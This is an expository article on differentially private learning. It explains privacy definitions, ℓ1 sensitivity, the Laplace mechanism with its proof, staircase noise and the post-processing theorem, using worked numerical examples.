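# Gradient perturbation for differentially private learning: the Laplace mechanism, post-processing and mixed gradients

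## What differential privacy promises about training data

A computation on personal data is differentially private if changing one person's record makes little difference to the probability of any result. The idea dates from a 2006 paper on statistical databases. Its journal version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), describes a trusted server that holds sensitive records and answers each query with the true value plus random noise. In machine learning, the query is a training run and the answer is a model. Gradient perturbation, the most common way to apply the idea there, adds the noise to the gradients, the vectors used to update the model at each training step.

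### What a gradient gives away

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A training example consists of features x (a patient's measurements, say) and usually a label y (whether the patient returned to hospital). A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the label. The per-example gradient is the gradient of that loss on one example: a vector with one coordinate per parameter, showing how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. Stochastic gradient descent draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and takes a short step in the opposite direction:

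θ_new = θ_old − η · (average of the per-example gradients in the batch)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step length. The procedure then draws another batch and repeats, often many thousands of times. Apart from any influence on choices such as η, the training data affect the model only through these gradients.

In a simple model such as logistic regression, one gradient is enough to recover the whole example. The model turns a weighted sum of the features x, plus a constant, into a probability p that the label y is 1. The gradient is (p − y)·x for the weights and p − y for the constant. Dividing the weights' gradient by the constant's gives x exactly, and the sign of p − y gives the label.

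Deep networks rarely allow such a neat division, but an attacker can search for the input instead. The attacker starts from a guess, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the observed one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, trace this method to Zhu and colleagues. Such attacks matter most in federated learning, where hospitals or phones keep their data and send only gradients or model updates to a server. According to *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026), later attacks extend to large batches, to leakage over several rounds of communication and to text from language models.

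Researchers disagree about how often such reconstruction works outside the laboratory. Valadi and colleagues attacked modern image classifiers and three object detectors, and concluded that reconstruction is improbable in up-to-date configurations, even from the gradient of a single image. But their attacker follows the training protocol and has no generative model of the victim's data, and attacks with such prior knowledge can be considerably stronger. They also leave open whether the result holds for data other than images. In a Swedish pilot, two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the shared weights might expose patient information, and the project went no further.

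A finished model can also leak its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B reproduced *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost verbatim from the book's first few words.

The results of reconstruction experiments depend on the attack used. A reconstruction may fail because the gradient contains too little information or because the search was poor. Differential privacy avoids this problem by restricting the computation itself, so its limit on leakage also holds for attacks nobody has invented yet.

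### Neighbouring datasets

The definition of differential privacy compares one computation on two neighbouring datasets, which differ in a single protected unit. The literature uses three main definitions of neighbours. Under add/remove, one dataset has one more record than the other. Under replace-one, both have the same size, and one record differs in any way. Under change-one-label, all the features agree and one example has a different label. This last version gives label differential privacy, which suits cases such as online advertising, where the facts about an advertisement are public and only the user's response to it is secret.

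The strength of a differential privacy guarantee depends on which changes to the dataset it covers. In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing a record changes the total by at most 1, while replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. Because any replacement amounts to a removal followed by an addition, *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide to the field, describes a replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong as an add/remove guarantee with the same parameter. A replace-one guarantee also covers a change of label, but label privacy does not protect the features.

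### Pure differential privacy

Let M be a randomised computation, such as a training run with noise. M satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M; the data are fixed. Since D and D′ can trade places, the bound works in both directions. It is often handier to look at one output o at a time. The privacy loss at o is

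ln( p_D(o) / p_D′(o) ),

where p_D and p_D′ are the probabilities (or densities) of o on the two datasets. Pure differential privacy keeps the privacy loss between −ε and ε for every output.

Differential privacy requires that an output that is impossible on one dataset also be impossible on each neighbour and therefore, changing one record at a time, on every dataset. Dwork (2011) points out in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that this rules out any direct view of the raw data. It also rules out every deterministic computation whose result depends on the data. Stochastic gradient descent draws its batches at random, but this randomness is generally not enough, because some parameter values are reachable only if a particular example was in a batch, and those values have probability zero once the example is removed.

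Randomised response, a survey technique that Warner published in 1965, is the smallest useful case. A respondent with a sensitive yes/no answer reports it truthfully with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and otherwise reports the opposite. The neighbouring datasets are "yes" and "no". A reported "yes" has probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) if the truth is yes and 1/(1+e^ε) if the truth is no, so the ratio is e^ε. For a reported "no", the ratio is e^−ε. The privacy loss is therefore always ε or −ε, so its magnitude is always the maximum that ε-differential privacy allows.

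At ε = 1 the respondent tells the truth 73.1% of the time. Any single report is therefore deniable, yet the survey still works. Suppose 10,000 people take part and 30% of them have "yes" as their true answer. The expected share of reported yeses is 0.731 × 0.30 + 0.269 × 0.70, or about 40.8%. An analyst who knows the probability of truth, p, can undo the distortion:

estimated share = (reported share − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

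The randomisation leaves a standard error of about 1 percentage point. At ε = 0.1, respondents tell the truth 52.5% of the time, and the error grows to about 10 points. Stronger privacy reduces accuracy, but a larger sample can recover some of it.

### How to read ε

Suppose an observer knows every record except one and is comparing two possible values for it. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the output equal the prior odds times the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two values. Pure differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε when neighbouring datasets are defined as those that differ by replacing one record.

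| ε | Odds grow at most by a factor of | A 50% belief rises at most to | A 1% belief rises at most to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

*Lowering the cost of anonymization* includes the often-quoted case in which a 50% belief rises to at most 75%, which corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The same limit applies to error rates. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) presents the guarantee as a limit on how well a test can detect whether a given example was in the data. Under pure differential privacy, the detection rate can be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate. At ε = 1, an attacker who tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate therefore detects at most 13.6% of the examples that were in the data.

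At ε = 10, the cap of e^ε hardly constrains a very well-informed observer. The ICLR Blogposts tutorial *Building Blocks of Differentially Private Training* treats ε ≤ 1 as a strong target and double digits as weak. Deep learning has usually settled for less than the strong target. Ponomareva and colleagues give ε ≤ 10 as the customary range, compared with values below one for ordinary database statistics, but they still see advantages in a weak, finite guarantee. This is defensible because e^ε is a ceiling for the worst pair of datasets and a very well-informed observer, and real attacks may fall far short of it. But then the reassurance comes mostly from evidence about attacks, the kind of evidence the definition was meant to replace.

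### Approximate differential privacy and the meaning of δ

Most private training of neural networks uses a relaxed version, approximate differential privacy, with a second parameter δ:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The slack δ can cover very different failures. At one extreme, a computation can satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and still publish each record in full with probability δ, as long as it otherwise reveals nothing. With a million records and δ = 0.00001, it exposes ten people on average. This is why the usual advice is to choose δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records.

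At the other extreme, the failure is mild. Randomised response with parameter 1.01 just fails to satisfy pure differential privacy at ε = 1, but it satisfies the approximate version with ε = 1 and δ ≈ 0.0073. Its privacy loss never exceeds 1 by more than 0.01, though it does exceed 1 whenever the respondent tells the truth, which happens about 73% of the time.

So δ is not, in general, the probability that the privacy loss exceeds ε, though many accounts, including Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's, describe it as the chance that the guarantee fails. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, warn that δ has no direct interpretation and that people often misread it. If the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the computation satisfies the approximate definition with those two values. The reverse implication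 gives a weaker bound. For a guarantee with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, for instance, a bound in the ICLR Blogposts tutorial shows only that the loss reaches 1 with probability at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

Both parameters also depend on what counts as one record. Ponomareva and colleagues consider a dataset in which each user contributes up to 20 examples. A guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example becomes ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per user, which is almost no protection.

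### Participation and general facts

Differential privacy limits only the additional harm a person may suffer from having their own record included in an analysis. Dwork illustrates this with Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms Mary, but it would have harmed her even if she had stayed out of the study, so differential privacy does not prevent that harm. In *Differential Privacy*, a primer for lay readers, Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) call the benchmark an opt-out scenario, meaning what an observer could learn about a person if the analysis had omitted that person's data.

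This also limits the odds table above. An insurer's estimate of Mary's cancer risk may change by far more than a factor of e^ε, because the insurer did not already know what everyone else's records would show. Kifer and colleagues therefore compare the conclusions an observer draws from the actual release with those the observer would draw if the data holder had replaced the person's record beforehand. Comparing the observer's beliefs before and after the release would mean counting every scientific discovery as a breach.

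The confusion has affected public debate. In 2021 Kenny and colleagues predicted the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from names and addresses. They found that their predictions were as accurate with census data released with differential privacy as with the older data, and concluded that the new method might not protect everyone. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the predictions rest on a pattern in the population, and change if a person moves house or takes another surname. They interpret the definition correctly, but a person may still object to being the target of such a prediction, and no choice of ε addresses that objection.

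A trained model may learn that a drug causes a rash, and apply this to a patient whose record was in its training data, without breaking the guarantee. If a private letter appears in 500 training documents, a guarantee for one document provides little assurance about the letter. Differential privacy also does not secure the raw data against theft or settle whether anyone consented to their use. Vendors sometimes promise more, for example that re-identification will be impossible. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines to help organisations assess such claims.

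### Four places for the noise

Private training can add noise to the data, the objective, the gradients or the final weights. Adding noise to the data, for example by applying randomised response to the labels, protects everything computed afterwards, but the noise has to mask each record separately and tends to reduce accuracy the most. Adding noise to the objective means adding a random term to the loss before minimising it. Noise can also be added to the final weights after ordinary training, in an amount that depends on how far one record could have moved them.

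Ponomareva and colleagues explain why adding noise to the objective or the final weights suits only fairly simple models. The proofs generally need a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training can get stuck, and many also need training to reach the exact minimum. Deep networks meet neither condition. Adding noise to the final weights also requires knowing how one example affects the outcome of thousands of training steps, which is hard to trace.

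Gradients are easier to control because training can shrink any per-example gradient that exceeds a fixed size. This limits how much one example can influence a step, whatever the loss function, and training can then add noise scaled to that limit. DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private deep learning, does this at every step, and the privacy loss accumulates over the run. The amount of noise a step needs depends on how we measure the change one example can cause. The Laplace mechanism, the basic tool for pure differential privacy, sums the absolute changes in all the coordinates.

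## How ℓ1 sensitivity sets the scale of Laplace noise

The Laplace mechanism adds random noise to a function's value before releasing it. The amount of noise depends on how much one person's data can change that value. Dwork and colleagues introduced the mechanism in 2006, in the same paper that defined differential privacy. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the field's standard textbook, presents it as one of the basic techniques. It works for any function with numerical output and finite sensitivity, whether the output is a single count, a table of counts or a gradient.

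### Sensitivity as a worst case

Let f be a function that turns a dataset into a list of d numbers. Its ℓ1 sensitivity is

Δ₁ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₁ over all neighbouring datasets D and D′.

Here ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |v_d| is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The maximum is over all possible pairs of neighbouring datasets. Δ₁ therefore depends only on the function, the permitted range of the data and the definition of neighbouring, so an analyst can calculate it before seeing the data.

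The most common case is a sum of numbers between L and U. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) gives its sensitivity as the larger of |L| and |U| under add/remove, and as U − L under replace-one. For the total age of a group of adults between 18 and 90, the sensitivity is 90 if a person can join or leave but 72 if one person replaces another, so replace-one does not always require more noise. If the numbers have no bounds, the sensitivity is infinite and no amount of Laplace noise is enough, so private sums first force every value into a fixed range.

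Complicated functions can still have low sensitivity. Dwork and colleagues consider how many links in a social network would have to change before the network became disconnected. Changing one link alters that number by at most 1, however large the network is.

The change that one record could cause in the dataset at hand is often far below the worst case, but fitting the noise to that smaller change can leak information about the data. Suppose an analyst publishes the median of five numbers between 0 and 100, under replace-one. For the dataset 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, the median stays 0 whichever number changes, so an analyst who fitted the noise to this dataset would add none and publish exactly 0. Changing one of the zeros to 100 gives the neighbouring dataset 0, 0, 0, 100, 100. Its median is also 0, but one more replacement could raise it to 100, so the analyst would add a lot of noise, and the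 probability of publishing exactly 0 would be zero. An output of exactly 0 therefore reveals which of the two datasets the analyst holds, even though their medians are equal, solely because the amount of noise differs.

In *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2011) let the noise scale depend on the dataset, but only through a smoothed bound that changes slowly between neighbouring datasets. The Laplace mechanism is simpler and uses the same noise scale for every dataset.

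### The Laplace distribution

A Laplace random variable Z with scale b has the density

p(z) = (1/(2b)) · exp(−|z|/b).

The density peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e for every distance b from zero. The noise has mean absolute value b and standard deviation √2·b. The probability that |Z| exceeds t is exp(−t/b), so |Z| exceeds 3b about 5% of the time.

Confusing the scale with the standard deviation weakens the privacy guarantee. The 2006 paper gives the standard deviation of Laplace noise with scale b as b, rather than √2·b, and recommends noise with standard deviation Δ₁/ε. A programmer who followed this literally would set the scale to Δ₁/(√2·ε), which gives a true privacy parameter of 1.41ε. The journal version by Dwork and colleagues gives the correct standard deviation. One of its two statements of the density multiplies by the scale in the exponent instead of dividing by it, but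 neither this error nor the earlier one affects the theorem.

### The proof

The Laplace mechanism outputs

M(D) = f(D) + (Z₁, …, Z_d),

where the Zᵢ are independent Laplace variables of scale b = Δ₁/ε. The theorem is that M satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε.

Fix two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and an output o. On dataset D, the mechanism produces o when the noise in each coordinate i equals oᵢ − fᵢ(D). Because the noise variables are independent, their densities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds the exponents:

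p_D(o) = (1/(2b))^d · exp(−‖o − f(D)‖₁ / b).

The same formula holds for D′. When we divide one density by the other, the factor in front cancels, because b is the same for both datasets. Taking logarithms gives the privacy loss:

ln( p_D(o) / p_D′(o) ) = ( ‖o − f(D′)‖₁ − ‖o − f(D)‖₁ ) / b.

By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from o to f(D′) is at most the distance by way of f(D):

‖o − f(D′)‖₁ ≤ ‖o − f(D)‖₁ + ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₁.

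Substituting this into the numerator leaves

privacy loss ≤ ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖₁ / b ≤ Δ₁/b = ε.

Swapping D and D′ shows that the loss is also at least −ε. So p_D(o) ≤ e^ε · p_D′(o) at every point o, and integrating both sides over any set S gives the inequality in the definition of pure differential privacy.

The output o, the number of coordinates d and the number of records do not appear in the final bound. A larger b also satisfies the bound, so b can be set using an upper bound on Δ₁ if the exact value is hard to find.

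Sensitivity is measured in the ℓ1 norm because the mechanism adds independent Laplace noise to each coordinate. Each coordinate contributes its absolute difference to the exponent, and the exponents add. Pure differential privacy does not require this norm. Dwork and colleagues also describe noise whose density falls exponentially with some other distance from the true value, and sensitivity must then be measured with that distance. The main drawback of independent Laplace noise for models with many parameters is that small changes in each of a million coordinates add up to a large ℓ1 change.

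### Why a smaller scale fails

Δ₁/ε is the smallest scale b at which Laplace noise guarantees ε-differential privacy. If f has a single output and two neighbouring datasets give f(D) = 0 and f(D′) = Δ₁, then any output below zero is closer to f(D) than to f(D′) by Δ₁, so its privacy loss is Δ₁/b. This loss exceeds ε if b is smaller than Δ₁/ε, and outputs below zero occur half the time on D. With several coordinates, the privacy loss is also Δ₁/b whenever the noise points away from f(D′) in every coordinate where f(D) and f(D′) differ. If k coordinates differ, this happens with probability 1/2^k, and any nonzero probability of exceeding ε violates pure differential privacy.

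An analyst who understates the sensitivity by a factor of c therefore gets a guarantee of cε instead of ε, as Casacuberta and colleagues point out. If the intended ε is 1 and the sensitivity is too low by a factor of 5, an output can be up to 148 times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour, rather than up to 2.7 times.

With the correct scale and ε = 1, half of the outputs in this example have a privacy loss of 1, another 18% have a loss of −1, and the remaining 32% fall in between. Laplace noise therefore uses most of the permitted loss on most outputs, but unlike randomised response, it does not always use all of it.

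Geng and Viswanath (2012), in *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, calculate how well an attacker can use a single Laplace output to distinguish two datasets that differ by the full Δ₁. At ε = 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, their formula gives a detection rate of 13.6%, the maximum that pure differential privacy permits. At a 25% false-alarm rate, the detection rate is 63.2%, below the maximum of 68.0%.

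### A count

Exact counts are unsafe even when they cover large groups. Dwork and Roth give the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait and how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether X has the trait.

One person changes a count by at most 1, so Δ₁ = 1. At ε = 1 the noise has scale 1, and the published count is off by more than 3 about 5% of the time. At ε = 0.1 it is off by more than 30 equally often. The noise does not grow with the size of the database. In the earlier survey of 10,000 people, randomised response at ε = 1 had an error of about 1 percentage point, or 100 people, while the Laplace mechanism has a standard error of 1.4 people. Unlike randomised response, however, the Laplace mechanism requires someone to hold everyone's true answers.

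If the database answers both questions about X, the output has two coordinates. Any other person with the trait appears in both counts, so Δ₁ = 2 and each answer needs noise of scale 2 at ε = 1. The difference between the two noisy answers then has a standard deviation of 4, while the true difference the attacker wants is 0 or 1. Similarly, k overlapping counts can have sensitivity k.

Counts of separate groups need much less noise. If a table sorts people into age bands, each person is in only one band. Adding or removing someone changes one entry by 1, so Δ₁ = 1. Replacing someone can lower one entry by 1 and raise another by 1, so Δ₁ = 2. Neither figure depends on the number of bands. According to Dwork and colleagues, the earlier approach treated each band as a separate query and added noise that grew with the square root of the number of bands.

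### A one-hot label

Classification software often stores a label as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per class, with a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. With classes cat, dog and horse, changing a label from cat to horse turns (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1). Two entries change by 1 each, so Δ₁ = 2, and the same holds for any larger number of classes. At ε = 1, every entry needs Laplace noise of scale 2. Choosing scale 1 because each entry changes by at most 1 would give ε = 2.

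A yes/no label can be stored as a single number, 0 or 1, because the second entry of the two-entry vector is always 1 minus the first. This halves the sensitivity, from 2 to 1. The two-entry vector needs more noise because its sensitivity counts the same change twice. The table compares three encodings at ε = 1. Its last column gives the lowest error rate a recipient can achieve when guessing the true label from the noisy output, if both labels are equally likely beforehand.

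| Encoding of a yes/no label | Δ₁ | Laplace scale | Error rate of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 30.3% |
| One number, −1 or +1 | 2 | 2 | 30.3% |
| Two entries, (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 37.9% |

Lower sensitivity helps only if the gap between the encoded values doesn't shrink in proportion. The −1/+1 encoding has twice the sensitivity of the 0/1 encoding, but its two values are also twice as far apart, so the noise is the same relative to the gap. The two-entry vector is worse because its sensitivity doubles while the gap within each entry stays at 1. The extra noise hides the label better on average, but the worst-case privacy loss is still ε, so the formal guarantee is no stronger.

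Dropping an entry from the label helps only when there are two classes. With three, the shortened labels are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and switching from the first to the second still changes two entries.

Randomised response misreports a yes/no label 26.9% of the time at ε = 1, a lower error rate than in any row of the table. Laplace noise is better suited to quantities that can take many values than to labels with only two.

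### A gradient with three coordinates

Take the logistic regression model from earlier, with two features, each rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The gradient for one example is (p − y)·(x₁, x₂, 1), where p is the predicted probability that y = 1. Suppose a patient has features 0.5 and −0.8, and the model predicts p = 0.7.

- If y = 1, the gradient is (−0.15, 0.24, −0.30).
- If y = 0, the gradient is (0.35, −0.56, 0.70).

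The absolute differences are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, which add up to 2.3. The prediction p cancels, so changing the label always changes the gradient by exactly ±(x₁, x₂, 1). Over all patients with features in the permitted range, the largest total is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. So Δ₁ = 3 under change-one-label, and at ε = 1 each coordinate needs noise of scale 3.

Under label differential privacy, the analyst can use 2.3 for this particular patient, provided the features are public. Neighbouring datasets then share the same features, so the amount of noise is the same for both possible labels and does not reveal the true one. If the features are private too, the scale must not depend on them. Replacing the entire record can change each coordinate from nearly −1 to nearly +1, so a safe bound on the sensitivity is 6.

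Laplace noise of scale 3 has a standard deviation of 4.2, while no coordinate of the gradient exceeds 1 in size. A single gradient with this much noise is almost useless for training, but averaging the gradients first greatly reduces the noise needed. Dwork and colleagues show that if every vector has an ℓ1 norm of at most γ, replacing one of n records changes the average by at most 2γ/n in ℓ1 norm. With γ = 3 and 1,000 patients, this bound is 0.006. Gradients in a deep network have no natural bound, so training has to impose one by clipping them.

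### Why Gaussian noise cannot give pure differential privacy

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a density proportional to exp(−z²/(2σ²)). Suppose again that f(D) = 0 and f(D′) = Δ. The privacy loss at output o is then

( (o − Δ)² − o² ) / (2σ²) = (Δ² − 2oΔ) / (2σ²).

This is linear in o, so for any σ the loss grows without bound as o decreases. With Δ = 1 and σ = 5, for example, the loss exceeds 1 when o is below −24.5. This happens on D only about five times in ten million, but it still breaks a guarantee that covers every output. Gaussian noise can therefore satisfy only approximate differential privacy, with δ > 0.

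Moving a distance Δ outwards always divides the Laplace density by the same factor, but it divides the Gaussian density by a factor that grows with distance from the centre. *Optimality of Staircase Mechanisms for Vector Queries under Differential Privacy* (Melbourne, Diaz and Asoodeh, 2026) states that adding noise gives pure differential privacy exactly when the noise density at any point is at most e^ε times the density at every other point within distance Δ. Gaussian noise fails this condition in its tails, and uniform noise fails it because its density drops to zero at the edge of its range.

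### When Laplace noise is not the least noise possible

Many mechanisms can satisfy the same ε, and Dwork and Roth stress that some are more accurate than others. Geng and Viswanath found that, for a function with a single real-valued output, the staircase mechanism has the lowest expected penalty for error, where the penalty is any symmetric function that rises with the size of the error, but not too fast.

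Laplace noise spreads the permitted fall in density evenly over each distance Δ. The staircase density stays flat and then takes the whole fall at once. For a parameter γ between 0 and 1, it has height a between 0 and γΔ and height a·e^(−ε) from γΔ to Δ. The pattern then repeats over each further interval of length Δ, at heights lower by another factor of e^(−ε), and the negative side mirrors the positive one. The constant

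a = (1 − e^(−ε)) / ( 2Δ(γ + e^(−ε)(1 − γ)) )

makes the total probability 1. The drops are a distance Δ apart, so the heights at two points within Δ of each other never differ by more than one drop, a factor of e^ε. The density therefore passes the test for pure differential privacy. At the same time, it puts more of its probability close to zero than the Laplace density does.

The best γ depends on how error is measured. Geng and Viswanath show that γ = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)) minimises the average absolute error, which is then Δ·e^(ε/2)/(e^ε − 1), compared with Δ/ε for Laplace noise.

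| ε | Average error, Laplace (in units of Δ) | Average error, staircase (in units of Δ) | Laplace ÷ staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 9.996 | 1.0004 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.960 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.138 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0067 | 15 |

At the strong guarantees for which pure differential privacy is most convincing, the staircase mechanism improves very little on the Laplace mechanism. The fifteenfold improvement comes at ε = 10, where the noise is smaller than 0.007Δ more than 99% of the time and the published value is nearly exact. Geng and Viswanath correctly conclude that low privacy requires very little noise, but this is because the guarantee at ε = 10 is so weak.

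The optimality result assumes that the output can be any real number or any integer, and that the noise designer knows only the function's sensitivity. It does not cover labels with two possible values, so it does not conflict with the advantage of randomised response for such labels. For integer-valued functions with sensitivity 1, such as counts, the best noise has a geometric distribution, the whole-number counterpart of the Laplace distribution. An analyst who publishes only single counts therefore gains little from the staircase mechanism.

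The theory took longer to develop for vectors, such as gradients. Geng and Viswanath (2013), in *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy: Multidimensional Setting*, solved the case of two coordinates, with error and sensitivity both measured in the ℓ1 norm. The optimal noise in this case is correlated across the coordinates. They conjectured that staircase noise remains optimal in any number of dimensions. Kulesza, Suresh and Wang (2025), in *General Staircase Mechanisms for Optimal Differential Privacy*, proved this for arbitrary norms, and Melbourne and colleagues extended the proof to every cost that increases with the norm of the error. In applied statistics, *Instance-Optimal Moment Estimation in the Add-Remove Model of Differential Privacy* (2026) uses both Laplace and staircase noise to estimate means, variances and covariances.

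Laplace noise still has the advantage that its privacy loss shrinks when a record moves the output less. If a record moves the output by only a tenth of Δ₁, the proof above limits the loss to ε/10. With staircase noise, even a tiny movement can carry the output across a drop in the noise density and produce the full loss of ε. *Optimality of the Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy* (2015) studies a stricter guarantee, Lipschitz privacy, under which the loss must shrink in proportion to the movement. Staircase noise fails this requirement, and for a single number Laplace noise has the smallest mean squared error of all additive noise that meets it. The difference matters for gradients because most examples move a gradient by much less than the worst case.

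The staircase is optimal for a single release, but *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) notes that it stops being optimal when the privacy losses of many releases add up. For a large number of releases, with noise measured by squared error, the best noise has a spiky density and is called the Cactus mechanism. A training run may release thousands of noisy gradients, so the best noise for one gradient may not be the best for the whole run.

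## Why post-processing preserves the guarantee

An optimiser scales the noisy gradient and uses it to update the model, engineers test and compress the model, and outsiders may attack it. By the post-processing theorem, none of these steps weakens the differential privacy guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the private data. Training can therefore add noise to the gradient and none in these later steps.

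### The theorem and its proof

Let M satisfy pure differential privacy with parameter ε, and let g be any function, deterministic or random, that does not depend on the private data. Then running M and applying g to its output also satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε.

Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, start with a deterministic g. Choose any set S of final results, and let T be the set of all outputs of M that g turns into members of S. If g rounds to the nearest whole number and S contains only 3, for example, T is the interval from 2.5 to 3.5. The final result lands in S exactly when the output of M lands in T, so

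Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S].

The middle inequality is the privacy guarantee for M. It applies to T because the definition of differential privacy covers every set of outputs.

Now let g flip coins. Each sequence r of coin flips turns g into a deterministic function g_r, for which the inequality above already holds. Averaging over the sequences gives

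Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Σ_r Pr[r] · Pr[g_r(M(D)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Σ_r Pr[r] · Pr[g_r(M(D′)) ∈ S] = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S].

This step holds only if the coin flips have the same probabilities on D and D′ and are independent of the noise inside M. For approximate differential privacy, the same proof works with δ added to the right-hand side, because averaging over the coin flips leaves δ unchanged.

The proof does not limit how long g runs or who runs it, so the theorem covers attackers as well as engineers. Removing names from a dataset offers no such protection. Fioretto and colleagues recall that in 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in health data the state had released without names. She matched the date of birth, sex and postcode against a public voter list, at a cost of $20. Under differential privacy, the voter list would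 be part of g, so using it would not weaken the guarantee.

### What the later computation may use

The function g may use the private output, fresh randomness and public information, meaning information that is the same on D and D′. O'Reilly's *Private Mechanisms* describes a private query as a pipeline of data transformations, then one private mechanism, then any number of postprocessors. In a training step, clipping and summing the gradients come before the noise, and the optimiser comes after it.

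Rounding a noisy gradient to save memory is safe because the rounding rule is public. Passing the gradient to an optimiser is also safe, even if the optimiser keeps a running average of earlier noisy gradients. Computing the next gradient, however, means reading the private data again, so that gradient needs its own noise, and its privacy loss adds to the total. A person can also do the post-processing. *APEx* (2017), which describes a system for exploring private data, counts an analyst's choices after seeing noisy answers as post-processing, because the analyst never sees the raw data.

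The theorem no longer applies if the post-processing "itself accesses the data", as *Smooth Sensitivity for Learning Differentially-Private yet Accurate Rule Lists* (2024) notes. Suppose a program has two noisy gradients and keeps whichever gives the lower loss on the private data. This choice can leak the data even though both gradients are already private. For example, consider logistic regression on a single patient with known features and a secret label y. Raising the predicted probability p that y = 1 lowers the loss if y = 1 and increases it if y = 0, so the program keeps the gradient that leads to the higher p if y = 1 and the lower p if y = 0. Anyone who sees both gradients and the choice can work out the label with certainty, however much noise the gradients contain.

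Publishing only the chosen gradient still leaves the privacy loss unbounded, because a very low p is far less likely to be the higher of two values than the lower, and the ratio of these probabilities grows without limit as p falls. Choosing by the loss on a public dataset would be safe. A separate private selection step would also work, but it would add to the total privacy loss.

Subtracting the noise breaks another premise, that post-processing uses only fresh randomness. If M outputs f(D) + Z, then subtracting Z recovers f(D) exactly. Z is not fresh, because the output of M already depends on it. In the averaging argument above, fixing the coin flips would also fix Z, so M would become deterministic and give no privacy. If a program stores the seed of its random number generator, anyone with access to the seed can do this subtraction.

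The definition of neighbouring datasets determines what counts as public. The patient in the earlier example has features 0.5 and −0.8, so the true gradient is a multiple of (0.5, −0.8, 1), whatever the label. Under label differential privacy, a recipient may use the known features to move the noisy gradient to the nearest multiple of this vector. With noise of scale 2.3, this cuts the expected squared error from 31.7 to 10.6 without weakening the privacy guarantee. If the features are secret, the same correction reveals them, because the result is an exact multiple of (0.5, −0.8, 1) and dividing it by its last coordinate gives both features.

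### Invertible and lossy maps

An invertible map leaves the privacy loss unchanged at every output. For instance, multiplying a noisy gradient by the learning rate rescales the densities for D and D′ by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The theorem also implies that the outputs before and after the map are equally private, since neither the map nor its inverse can weaken a guarantee. In plain stochastic gradient descent, anyone can recover the noisy gradient from the learning rate and the model's parameters before and after a step. Publishing both versions of the model therefore reveals exactly as much as publishing the noisy gradient and the earlier version.

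A lossy map merges several outputs into one. The probability ratio for the merged output is a weighted average of the original ratios, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It may equal the largest, in which case ε does not improve. Suppose the true value is 0 or 1 and the Laplace mechanism adds noise of scale 1, so ε = 1. As before, the last column gives the error rate of the best guess.

| Published output | Largest privacy loss | Error rate of the best guess |
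|---|---|---|
| The noisy number | 1 | 30.3% |
| Whether it exceeds 0 | 1 | 34.2% |
| Whether it exceeds 0.5 | 0.83 | 30.3% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% |

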